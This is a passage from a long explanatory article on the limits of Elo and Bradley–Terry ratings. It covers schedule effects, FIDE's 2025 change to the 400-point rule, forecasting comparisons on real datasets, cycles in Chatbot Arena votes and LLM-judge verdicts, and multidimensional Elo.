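where size means the square root of the sum of squares over the whole table of log-odds. The softened rock-paper-scissors scores 3.7. The game in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, scores 0.54. They call a game predominantly transitive if it scores below 1. The measure requires an estimate of the win probability for every pair, and in their simulations it took more than 1000 games per pair to get close to the true value.

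They also write that if ratings depend on the pairings, "the scores lose meaning". That goes too far, because the ratings still summarise how players did against the opponents they faced, and can forecast more games of the same kind. But they don't measure strength independently of the schedule.

### Copies of a player

Adding a player changes the schedule for everyone else, even if the new player is identical to an existing one. Suppose a second Scissors joins the softened game and all pairs meet equally often. The two Scissors players draw level, and their ratings can be set to 0. Rock now has two opponents it usually beats and one it usually loses to, while Paper has the reverse. By symmetry, Rock settles at some log-strength $x$ and Paper at $-x$. Rock's expected wins equal its actual ones when

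$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}} + \frac{2}{1+e^{-x}} = 0.25 + 2 \times 0.75 = 1.75$$

The solution is $x$ = 0.253, or 44 rating points. Elo therefore puts Rock 88 points above Paper and gives it a 62% chance in their games, although Rock still wins only 25% of them. More copies make the error larger:

| Scissors players | Rock's rating | Paper's rating | Elo's forecast for Rock against Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
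| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | +44 | −44 | 62% |
| 3 | +72 | −72 | 70% |
| 5 | +105 | −105 | 77% |
| 10 | +140 | −140 | 83% |

As the number of Scissors players increases, the forecast approaches 90%, the value it would have if Rock and Paper never played each other. This happens because their games against each other become a smaller share of the games they play. With ten Scissors players, Rock and Paper each play ten games against a Scissors for every game against each other.

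Balduzzi and colleagues warn that someone can inflate an agent's rating by adding many copies of an agent it beats. This works only if the agent beats the copied one more often than the ratings predict. For example, Novice is a weak player who loses to Rock, Paper and Scissors 90% of the time. Adding copies of Novice would not change any rating gaps, because Elo's forecasts for Novice's games are already exact.

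They are concerned with populations of AI agents, where copies are common. In population-based training, developers train many agents together and regularly replace weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. If developers use Elo ratings to judge which agents are strong, each round of copying changes the ratings used for the next. In the example with two Scissors players, Paper has the lowest rating, so a copy of Rock might replace it, leaving no agent that beats Rock.

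Balduzzi and colleagues argue that adding redundant copies of an agent should not change the result of an evaluation. Some alternatives to Elo meet this requirement. With Elo, a person has to decide which agents are too similar to include separately, and two agents that look different may play the same way.

### A confident ranking in the wrong order

Uneven pairings can also reverse the order of players in a game without any circles. Tang and colleagues construct a game with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest. The game is strongly transitive, with these win probabilities:

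| | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Player 2 | 1% | – | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Player 3 | 1% | 40% | – | 60% | 99% |
| Player 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | – | 51% |
| Player 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | – |

If every pair played equally often, Elo would rank all five players correctly. But here only four pairs meet, each equally often: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 4 and 5, and 5 and 3. The ratings of players 2 and 3 are therefore linked only through players 4 and 5. Player 2 beats player 4 by a moderate margin, player 4 is almost level with player 5, and player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of their games. Player 2 would also beat player 5 99% of the time, but they never meet, so this advantage doesn't raise player 2's rating.

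Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and used the bootstrap, the resampling method described earlier, to calculate margins of error. They fitted ratings to 100 resampled sets of games and recorded the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In Elo points, with player 5 fixed at 0, the results are:

| Player | Rating with unlimited games | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
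| 1 | 952 | 844 to 926 |
| 2 | 155 | 125 to 203 |
| 3 | 799 | 726 to 813 |
| 4 | 7 | −12 to 54 |
| 5 | 0 | fixed |

Player 3 finishes about 644 points above player 2. That gap corresponds to a 98% chance of beating player 2, but player 3 actually wins 40% of the games between them. Their bootstrap intervals are hundreds of points apart, so anyone reading them would confidently rank player 3 higher. The bootstrap measures how much the ratings would change with different luck on the same schedule, so it can't detect an error caused by the schedule. More games on that schedule would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values.

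The example is artificial, with 99% favourites and six of the ten pairings missing, but uneven schedules are normal. Tang and colleagues measured the correlation between opponents' ratings in eight real datasets. It was 0.57 for Scrabble, 0.46 for StarCraft, 0.40 for online chess, 0.37 for comparisons of language models and 0.19 for tennis. Only the data on Hearthstone decks showed a negative correlation, and it was slight. In chess, most games were between players less than 20 percentile points apart in the rating order. In such data, comparisons between players far apart in the rating order therefore depend mostly on chains of intermediate opponents.

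### When ratings decide the pairings

Online games often use ratings to match players of similar strength. The distribution of pairings then changes whenever the ratings do, so the theorem about a single resting point no longer applies.

Suppose a matchmaker for the softened rock-paper-scissors pairs only players who are next to each other in the rating order. If Paper is first, Rock second and Scissors third, Paper never plays Scissors. The ratings move towards +191, 0 and −191, which preserves the order and therefore the pairings. The orders Rock, Scissors, Paper and Scissors, Paper, Rock sustain themselves in the same way. If all three players start with equal ratings, luck in the early games determines which of them ends up ranked first.

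The other three orders do not last. If Scissors is first, Rock second and Paper third, each player usually loses to the one directly below, so the ratings move closer together until two players swap places. Any swap produces one of the three lasting orders. With K = 20 the ratings still fluctuate, and an unusual run of results could change one lasting order into another.

Bolsinova, Gergely and Brinkhuis (2024) studied learning systems based on Elo and observed that ratings may fail to converge when the system chooses pairings according to current ratings. Hamilton and colleagues explain this by the ratings' dependence on pairings, since every change in the pairings can move the point the ratings are heading towards. In an additive game, this cause of instability is absent because all connected schedules share the same resting point.

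Even so, forecasts can remain good. Tang and colleagues simulated 1000 players in transitive games that did not fit the Bradley–Terry model. Each game matched a randomly chosen player with an opponent within 100 places in the current Elo ranking, while the true win probabilities gradually changed. Elo still forecast the games reasonably well. This fits their regret bound, which holds for any sequence of pairings. But the bound covers only games that take place, so it does not guarantee good forecasts for games between players whom the matchmaker keeps apart. The simulation also changed the matchmaking and the players' strengths together, so their effects are hard to separate.

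### Chess and the 400-point rule

Elite chess players seldom face amateurs, so there is little direct evidence of how they would score. For many years, FIDE has limited the effect of such games by counting any rating difference above 400 points as 400. Its table gives the favourite an expected score of 0.92 at that gap. A top grandmaster with K = 10 therefore gained at least 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent.

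In September 2025, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, needed to reach 40 classical games to compete for a rating-based place in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects the world championship challenger. He entered the Iowa Open and the Louisiana State Championship, where he gained nine rating points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800 (*FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'*, 2025). This raised his rating to 2816, equalling his peak of a decade earlier (*October 2025 FIDE Ratings*, 2025).

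FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 and above from 1 October 2025. It said the change would affect about 70 grandmasters and make ratings reflect performance "against a pool of statistically equal opponents". Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, described the aim as "No more farming". He said Nakamura had triggered the change, but at least five other players at this level had regularly entered events with many very low-rated opponents.

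Under the new rule, a favourite who is more than 735 points ahead has an expected score of 1.00 in FIDE's table. The favourite's rating therefore stays the same after a win, falls by 5 points after a draw and falls by 10 after a loss.

The best available figures suggest that both versions of the rule are inaccurate. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE, examined 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023 between players rated 2600 to 2799 and opponents rated below 2000. He told Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, that the favourites scored 96.5%, which is more than the 92% expected with the cap and less than the nearly 100% expected without it. With 199 games, the standard error is at most 1.3 percentage points, so the difference from 92% is very unlikely to be chance.

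If expected scores were exact, a player could not gain points on average by choosing particular opponents. At an actual score of 96.5%, a grandmaster with K = 10 gains about 0.45 points per game on average under the cap, but loses about 0.35 under the new rule when the gap exceeds 735. In Sonas's example of 13 such games with a typical score of 12½, the player gains about 5 points with the cap and loses about 5 without it.

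The cap also disables Elo's usual self-correction, because the expected score stays at 92% no matter how high the rating climbs. If a player scores 96.5% against weak opponents and plays nobody else, their rating therefore never levels off.

Sonas's main concern was the jump at the 2650 threshold. A player rated just below 2650 can expect to gain points from the same games in which a player rated 2650 can expect to lose them. A player who faced only opponents rated around 1900 would therefore tend to drift towards 2650, whether they started above or below it. Sonas suggested that a cap of 500 or 600 points might have been better, because the expected scores of 96% or 98% would be closer to the actual results and a win would still raise the winner's rating.

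Other critics objected to the way FIDE had made the change and to its likely effects. TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points*, reports the complaint of the Polish grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja that this was the fourth wording of the rule in four years:

| Period | Games to which the 400-point cap applied |
|---|---|
| Until December 2021 | All |
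| January 2022 to February 2024 | One per tournament, the game with the largest gap |
| March 2024 to September 2025 | All |
| From October 2025 | All for players below 2650, none for players at 2650 or above |

Macieja also argued that the Elo formula underestimates weaker players at very large rating gaps, so the rule would make top players lose points on average. This is consistent with Sonas's figures. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations, but said none were necessary.

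The English grandmaster David Howell called the cut-off arbitrary and said that the rule would mainly hurt players who depend on open tournaments for their income. He proposed a minimum average rating for opponents that would apply only to qualification for the Candidates. Levy Rozman, an international master and YouTuber, pointed out that players need high ratings to be invited to top tournaments. Sutovsky defended the threshold by saying that players above 2650 rarely face low-rated opponents, while those between 2500 and 2650 mostly play in large open events and keep the cap.

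The rule change had its first effect within a month. Nakamura won an event in Canada with 5½ points from six games but lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). If all six opponents were at least 400 points below him, he would have lost only 0.2 points under the old rule.

FIDE (2024) had already adopted a stricter rule for rapid and blitz chess. Since December 2024, games between players 600 or more points apart don't count for ratings if either player is rated above 2600. FIDE's software didn't apply the rule until September 2025, when a correction removed points from the blitz specialists Oleksandr Bortnyk and Daniel Naroditsky. Sutovsky said that most of Bortnyk's recent gains had come from hundreds of games against players nearly 1000 points below him. Bortnyk replied that he simply played in the few blitz tournaments available to him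 in the United States.

In July 2026, FIDE abolished the place awarded by rating in the 2028 Candidates, which removed the incentive for trips like Nakamura's to Iowa and Louisiana. All eight players will now qualify through results in major tournaments and season-long competitions.

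## How far do real games depart from the model, and how well does Elo predict them?

The examples so far mostly used made-up win probabilities. In real data most pairs of players may never meet, and players can improve or decline while the games are going on. Tang and colleagues studied how Elo copes with these conditions in eight collections of results:

| Dataset | Players | Games | Average games per player |
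|---|---|---|---|
| Go (online) | 426,105 | 12.9 million | 60 |
| Chess (online) | 184,920 | 11.6 million | 125 |
| StarCraft | 22,056 | 427,042 | 39 |
| Scrabble | 15,374 | 1.5 million | 201 |
| Tennis (professional) | 7245 | 190,230 | 53 |
| Renju | 5013 | 124,948 | 50 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 1.5 million | 23,157 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 62,453 | 4626 |

Renju is a stricter form of five-in-a-row. In the last two rows the "players" are language models and types of deck in the card game Hearthstone.

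### Testing the Bradley–Terry model

Tang and colleagues randomly split each dataset in half and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the second half twice, once in its plain form and once with two extra terms that use the players' first-half ratings. If the model is true, the extra terms can improve the fit only by chance. The test statistic is twice the reduction in total log loss, and it is used to compute a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if the model were true.

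The test rejected the model in all eight datasets. The p-value was about 0.001 for the language models and below 0.0001 for everything else.

The details of the test affect what this result means. If $r$ stands for a first-half rating, the extended model's log-odds for player $i$ against player $j$ are

$$s_i - s_j + a\,r_i + b\,r_j$$

When $b = -a$, the extra terms only shift the strengths, which the plain model can do by itself. The remaining term, in $r_i + r_j$, favours whichever player is listed first. But Tang and colleagues listed the two players in random order, to remove any advantage from moving first, so this term shouldn't improve the fit either. In principle, this version of the test can therefore hardly detect any departure from the model. The very large statistics in some datasets may partly come from fits that stopped before reaching their minimum. The same version failed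 to reject the model for Hearthstone, for the language models and for Blotto, a game full of cycles.

For Hearthstone and the language models, Tang and colleagues therefore used different extra terms, which can capture matchup patterns that rating differences can't represent. Those two rejections are direct evidence that the games are not additive.

A second test used each player's running Elo rating just before the game. It rejected the model in all eight datasets with a step size equivalent to a K of about 14, but with a K of about 2 it did not reject the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). This test is sensitive to changes over time, because a recently improved player's running rating contains more information than one constant strength. For the six games between people, the rejections are therefore better evidence that players' strengths changed than that the matchups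 follow any particular pattern.

The test rejects a transitive game if it isn't additive, and an additive game if its players improve, so none of the rejections shows that players beat each other in circles. Tang and colleagues note that cycles are difficult to test for directly because most pairs of players in such datasets have never met. With millions of games, even a tiny departure from the model becomes detectable, so a small p-value doesn't mean the departure is large.

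### How well the ratings forecast

A more practical measure is how well each system forecasts the next game. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with Glicko and TrueSkill, which also use one skill number per player, and with two more flexible systems. One is a relative of multidimensional Elo that gives each player two lists of four numbers and can represent cycles. The other uses the raw win rate between the two players, starting from ten imaginary games split 5–5. The table shows the average log loss, with the lowest value in each row in bold:

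| Dataset | Elo | Glicko | TrueSkill | Multi-number rating | Raw pairwise win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.6443 | 0.6375 | **0.6321** | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 0.6391 | 0.6349 | **0.6308** | 0.6387 | – |
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | **0.5689** | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Scrabble | **0.6730** | 0.6766 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6232 | **0.6209** | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
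| Renju | 0.6039 | 0.6100 | **0.5995** | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6894 | **0.6847** | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | **0.6602** | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

All the systems had a lower loss than the 0.693 of a coin-flip forecast, though sometimes only slightly. Elo's loss of 0.673 for Scrabble equals the average loss of a forecaster who correctly gives the favourite a 60% chance in every game. Its loss of 0.571 for StarCraft corresponds to favourites with about a 74% chance.

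A system with one skill number per player forecast best in seven of the eight datasets. Plain Elo beat the multi-number rating in five and lost to it in chess, Go and Hearthstone. TrueSkill beat both in chess and Go. One likely reason is that it changes ratings more for players whose skill is uncertain, which helps when many players have few games.

The smallest differences in the table mean little, because Tang and colleagues chose the best settings for each system using the same games, and the losses have no margins of error. They also made Elo's rating updates shrink as games accumulated, so a federation with a constant K might get somewhat different results.

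### Why simple ratings often win

A system's average loss has two parts:

average loss = loss of its best fixed settings + average regret

The first part is the error that remains even with the best possible numbers, because the model doesn't match the game. The second part is the extra error from estimating those numbers from the results. Giving each player more numbers reduces the first part but usually increases the second.

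Using each pair's raw win rate is the extreme case, because the 22,056 StarCraft players form 243 million pairs and the dataset has only one game for every 570 of them. Forecasts from these win rates are therefore close to 50% for most games, and their loss is 0.675 compared with Elo's 0.571. Elo can forecast a first meeting between two players because their ratings reflect their games against others.

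By a standard approximation, fitting $d$ numbers to $T$ games adds about $d/(2T)$ to the log loss on new games. With $c$ numbers and $m$ games per player, this equals $c/m$. At 50 games per player, one number per player adds about 0.02, while eight add about 0.16, which is more than Elo's entire advantage over coin flips in tennis. The multi-number rating does much better than this in practice because its numbers start near zero and move in small steps. In Hearthstone, with 4626 games per deck, eight numbers per deck add only about 0.002, and the multi-number rating beats Elo by 0.005.

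Tang and colleagues saw the same effect when they simulated transitive games that didn't fit the Bradley–Terry model, using 100,000 games each time. With 1000 players, who had about 200 games each, Elo predicted better because it can learn its ratings from fewer games. With 100 players, who had about 2000 each, the more flexible systems could predict better than Elo. In the simulation described earlier, with changing strengths and pairings based on ratings, the multi-number forecasts became much worse, but Elo's did not. The multi-number rating has no general guarantee like Elo's regret bound, because its loss is not convex.

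### Where more numbers help

In the real datasets, learning the ratings was typically the main source of prediction error until the pool had played about 1000 games for every player in it. Since each game involves two players, each player had played about 2000 games on average by then, which would take more than five years at one rated game a day.

The multi-number rating outperformed Elo on several datasets near or above this level, including Hearthstone. Another was the Go data after Tang and colleagues removed everyone with fewer than 5000 games. The 480 remaining players averaged about 2150 games against one another. A third dataset covered 2862 very active online players of eight chess variants, with about 8200 games each. It combines all the variants, so a player who is strong in one and weak in another may not have a single strength.

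The other two datasets, AlphaStar and Blotto, came from tables of win probabilities between computer strategies. The AlphaStar data contain 888 versions of DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In Blotto, each player secretly divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields, and the side with more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. With ten soldiers and five battlefields, there are 1001 possible plans. For both datasets, Tang and colleagues used the true win probability as the "result" of each game, which removes luck and makes the patterns easier to learn. When they used random wins and losses instead, the amount of data still largely determined how each system performed.

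This helps reconcile the study with the findings of Bertrand and colleagues, who reported that ratings with several numbers per player predict much better than Elo. They took tables of win rates, hid 20% of the entries and used each method to predict them. The methods could learn from fairly accurate win rates for most pairs, whereas a federation typically has only a few games for some pairs and none for the rest.

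Bertrand and colleagues also measured how Elo's errors grow as a game becomes more cyclic. They mixed the log-odds of an additive game with those of a cyclic one and calculated Elo's typical error on the hidden win rates:

| Share of the additive game in the mix | Elo's typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 50% | 19 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 0% | 28 |

### Which games contain cycles

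*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that many real games have the same shape when their strategies are stacked by strength and the width of the stack shows how much room there is for cycles. The stack is narrow at the bottom, widest in the middle and narrow again at the top. The paper includes noughts and crosses, chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 in this class.

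Noughts and crosses shows why the shape is narrow at the top. Two perfect players always draw, so perfect players can't form a cycle in which each beats the next. At the bottom, players lose to almost everyone. In the middle there are many ways to be partly good, and one player's strengths may match another's weaknesses. Many textbook games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no levels of skill and so don't have this shape.

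If this picture is right, Elo should reliably separate strong players from weak ones but make more mistakes among middling players with similar ratings. But the picture describes the strategies a game allows, and human players may use only a small part of them.

Bertrand and colleagues looked for cycles among human players in 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million StarCraft II games, keeping only pairs who had met many times. They fitted a model with two numbers per player to each set of win rates. This model is always either fully transitive or fully cyclic, so the best fit shows which pattern dominates. For chess, the fit was fully transitive with pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with pairs who had met more than 200 times.

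They conclude that chess and StarCraft are both mainly transitive, and chess more so. The result applies to players who meet often and describes only the largest pattern in the data, so smaller cycles could exist in either game. In the eight-dataset study, Elo's forecasts were best for StarCraft. A game can contain more cycles than chess and still be easier to forecast if the players who meet differ more in skill.

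### A circle among chess programs

Computer players can play each other as often as an experimenter likes, which makes circles easier to detect. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a family of neural networks that choose chess moves without searching ahead. To rate them and their rivals, Badanin had nearly every model play 1000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, weakened to a nominal rating of 2000.

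The model PLAYER-BASE was rated 1890, below Otter at 2021 and ChessLFM, which was allowed to search a few moves ahead, at 2001. Under Elo, these ratings imply expected scores for PLAYER-BASE of 32% against Otter and 35% against ChessLFM. In matches of 1000 games each, it scored 56.1% against Otter and 57.5% against ChessLFM.

Otter, Stockfish and PLAYER-BASE form a circle, with each scoring more than half against the next. Badanin also fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to all 64,746 games among 20 players. With Stockfish fixed at 2000, PLAYER-BASE rose to 2006 and Otter fell to 1972. The table compares the forecasts from both sets of ratings:

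| Pairing | Actual score of the first player | Forecast from games against Stockfish only | Forecast from all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter against Stockfish | 53% | 53% | 46% |
| Stockfish against PLAYER-BASE | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| PLAYER-BASE against Otter | 56% | 32% | 55% |

Using all the games corrects the forecast for PLAYER-BASE against Otter but makes the other two forecasts wrong. Badanin writes that one number per model "cannot absorb the remaining intransitivity".

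The triangle sum is about 1.0, compared with 3.30 for the softened rock-paper-scissors. Its standard error is about 0.1, so the game among these three is clearly not additive. It is less certain that they beat each other in a circle, because the 95% interval for Otter's rating against Stockfish, 2002 to 2041, barely excludes an even score.

The weakened Stockfish's unusual play may explain the circle. It mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, so a model that is good at exploiting those mistakes can score better against it than against other programs. The schedule also matters because the rival models never played each other, so the ratings from all the games depend on how each rival did against Stockfish and Badanin's own models.

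In *ArtifactArena*, Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026) describe a contest with a more dominant winner. They asked 21 language models to design robots that tried to push each other off a platform in a physics simulation. In a tournament of the best designs, the highest-rated robot, designed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won 91% of its matches. Further down the ratings, some robots lost to lower-rated ones. When Tiwary and colleagues replayed a tournament of 21 robots from new starting positions, 201 of the 210 pairs kept the same order in the ratings. The order was therefore not mainly luck, but a replay with the same opponents can't show whether one number describes each robot well.

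### People's votes on language models

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* that the Bradley–Terry ratings behind many leaderboards can misrank language models if people's preferences contain cycles.

The Chatbot Arena votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but seemingly by too little for extra numbers per chatbot to improve the average forecast. The chatbots have far more games than the 2000 or so at which extra numbers usually start to help, yet the multi-number rating did no better than Elo. Tang and colleagues found that even its best fit in hindsight was almost the same as the best fit with one number per chatbot.

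Smaller samples of Arena votes show a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from an early release of the data. GPT-4 beat every other model in the selection, but the win rates violated some of the stricter forms of transitivity.

These results average over many people and many kinds of question, which can both hide cycles and create them. One model might beat another on coding questions and lose on poetry, and the overall win rate would not show either result. In the earlier example with three judges, majorities preferred Rock, Paper and Scissors in a circle even though each judge had a consistent order. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looks for cyclic patterns in 57,477 Arena comparisons and lists this mixing as a caveat. Luck can also produce apparent cycles, so the paper compares the real votes with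 2000 sets of votes simulated from a fitted Bradley–Terry model.

### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

Human votes are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to compare the answers instead. Such a judge may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. For sets of three language models, they had two judges each compare the models' answers to the same instructions, and counted the instructions on which a judge's preferences formed such a cycle. They showed the judges each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

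| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large gap, then small gap | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small gap, then large gap | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small gaps between all three | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that decided each of the three comparisons by a coin flip would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, though less so when comparing models of similar quality.

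*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested other judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Much of the inconsistency seems to come from order effects and close calls. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when the two summaries swapped places. Among sets of three summaries with a clear verdict on every pair, at most 1.7% formed a cycle. This filter tends to remove the closest comparisons, where cycles are most likely, so the result doesn't show that judges are consistent in general. Xu and colleagues still found some cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts after applying a similar filter.

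Cycles between close answers may do little harm to a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of the measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the order of the models. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. The averages were still not additive: GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo's should also have won 68%, but they won 72%.

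Small departures like this can change a ranking if every model faces only one common opponent, as on some leaderboards. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different model as the common opponent each time. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, although some of the changes were probably due to chance between closely matched models. Playing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings slightly raised the rank correlation with human votes, from 0.950 to 0.964.

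Even when AI judges put models in the right order, they can get the rating gaps wrong. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared ratings from eight AI judges with ratings from human votes for 55 models. Depending on the judge, the rank correlation was 0.87 to 0.98, but the average error was 28 to 63 rating points. The judges exaggerated the gaps, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low.

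Kargi and Salinas trace this mainly to counting every preference as a full win, however slight. A judge that scores two answers 9 and 8 then has the same effect on the ratings as one that scores them 8 and 2. When they converted the score differences into win probabilities before fitting the ratings, the average error fell to about 18 points.

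## Can a rating with several numbers predict cyclic results?

A rating with several numbers can predict a cycle if the forecast depends on how the two players' numbers combine. Multidimensional Elo (mElo), which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives each player an ordinary rating plus a short vector, or list of numbers. In the simplest version the vector has two numbers, $u$ and $v$. If $s$ is the rating in log-strength units, the log-odds that player $i$ beats player $j$ are

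$$L_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + (u_i v_j - v_i u_j)$$

The first part is the rating difference, as in Elo. The second is the rotation term, which can help a player against one opponent and hurt them against another.

Log-odds must change sign when the players swap places. If A's log-odds against B are 1.10, B's against A must be −1.10. Swapping $i$ and $j$ turns the rotation term into $u_j v_i - v_j u_i$, which is the negative of the original. A simpler term such as $u_i u_j$ would not work because swapping the players leaves it unchanged. At equal ratings, a value of 1 would give both players a 73% chance of winning.

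Several skill scores combined with fixed weights reduce to a single number. The rotation term avoids this because the opponent's $v$ acts as the weight on the player's $u$, so the same skill can matter a lot against one opponent and little against another.

Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims had already used this idea in their 2016 blade-chest model. *The Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) gives its formula. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for vulnerability. A's advantage over B is how well A's blade matches B's chest, minus how well B's blade matches A's chest, plus the difference in their ratings. If the blade and the chest are single numbers, $u$ and $v$, this is the mElo formula above.

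### Three arrows for rock-paper-scissors

If we draw each player's vector as an arrow from the origin to $(u, v)$, the rotation term equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from $i$'s arrow anticlockwise to $j$'s. The term therefore gives $i$ an advantage when $j$'s arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from $i$'s, and the advantage is greatest at a quarter turn.

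For the softened rock-paper-scissors, give all three players the same rating and place their arrows 120 degrees apart. Each favourite needs log-odds of 1.10, so the length $a$ must satisfy $a^2 \sin 120° = 1.10$, which gives $a$ = 1.13. One possible set of vectors is:

| Player | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1.126 | 0 |
| Rock | −0.563 | 0.975 |
| Scissors | −0.563 | −0.975 |

For Paper against Rock, the rotation term is 1.126 × 0.975 − 0 × (−0.563) = 1.10, so Paper's chance of winning is 75%. The favourite also has a 75% chance in each of the other two pairings.

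Novice loses to each of the others 90% of the time. Giving Novice a rating 382 points below theirs and a vector of (0, 0) produces the right forecast for all of Novice's games without changing the other forecasts.

Larger groups of players may need more numbers. mElo can give each player several pairs of $u$ and $v$ and add up one rotation term for each pair. Given enough pairs, it can represent any win matrix with no certain wins.

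### Learning the vectors from results

Like Elo's update, mElo's is gradient descent on the log loss. Let $\delta$ be player $i$'s result minus the forecast. The ratings change as in Elo, and the vectors change by

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,\delta\,v_j, \qquad v_i \leftarrow v_i - \eta\,\delta\,u_j$$

$$u_j \leftarrow u_j - \eta\,\delta\,v_i, \qquad v_j \leftarrow v_j + \eta\,\delta\,u_i$$

where the right-hand sides all use the values from before the game. If $i$ does better than forecast, $i$'s arrow moves towards the direction a quarter turn clockwise from $j$'s, where the advantage over $j$ would be greatest.

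Suppose Rock beats Paper in an upset and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. From Paper's side, $\delta$ is 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. Paper's vector changes from (1.126, 0) to (1.053, −0.042), and Rock's from (−0.563, 0.975) to (−0.563, 0.891). If we ignore the rating changes, Paper's forecast against Rock falls from 75% to 71%, but its forecast against Scissors rises from 25% to 26%, whereas in Elo a loss lowers a player's forecasts against everybody.

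### The Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo and mElo on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and Zen, an unrelated program. They squared the differences between forecast and actual win rates, added them up and took the square root. The result was 0.85 for Elo and 0.35 for mElo with one pair of numbers. The win matrix has 56 entries, so these results correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 5 percentage points.

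Three of the programs beat one another in a cycle: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, which estimates who is winning; a version with a policy network, which suggests moves; and Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

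Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while mElo gets all three right.

However, this comparison used the same win rates for fitting and testing. Elo used eight numbers to describe the 28 matchups and mElo used 24 numbers, so mElo was almost certain to fit better. The results show that mElo can represent this circle, but not that it would predict new matchups.

### Two numbers and no rating

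Bertrand and colleagues use a simpler model, the disc model, which drops the separate rating and keeps only the rotation term. Each player has two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the log-odds are $u_i v_j - v_i u_j$. Elo is the special case where every player has $v = 1$, because the log-odds become $u_i - u_j$ and $u$ is an ordinary rating.

They fitted this model to the chess and StarCraft II games described earlier. A geometric test shows whether a fitted disc is transitive or cyclic. Each player is plotted as a point $(u, v)$, and an imaginary rubber band is stretched around all the points. The game is fully cyclic if the origin is inside the band and fully transitive if it is outside.

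This is because each player is the favourite against anyone less than half a turn anticlockwise. If the origin is outside the band, all the arrows fit within half a turn, so each player is the favourite against everyone further anticlockwise, which gives a consistent order. If the origin is inside, there is no gap of half a turn or more between neighbouring arrows, so each player is the favourite against the next one anticlockwise, all the way round.

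A single disc can't represent a game that is partly cyclic and partly transitive, such as the softened rock-paper-scissors with Novice. The arrows for Rock, Paper and Scissors add up to zero, so Novice's log-odds against them must also add up to zero, which means Novice could not lose to all three. One solution is to add several discs together, each with its own two numbers per player. Bertrand and colleagues prove that any table of log-odds is a sum of such discs, and that at most one disc in the standard decomposition is transitive.

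### Strength and consistency

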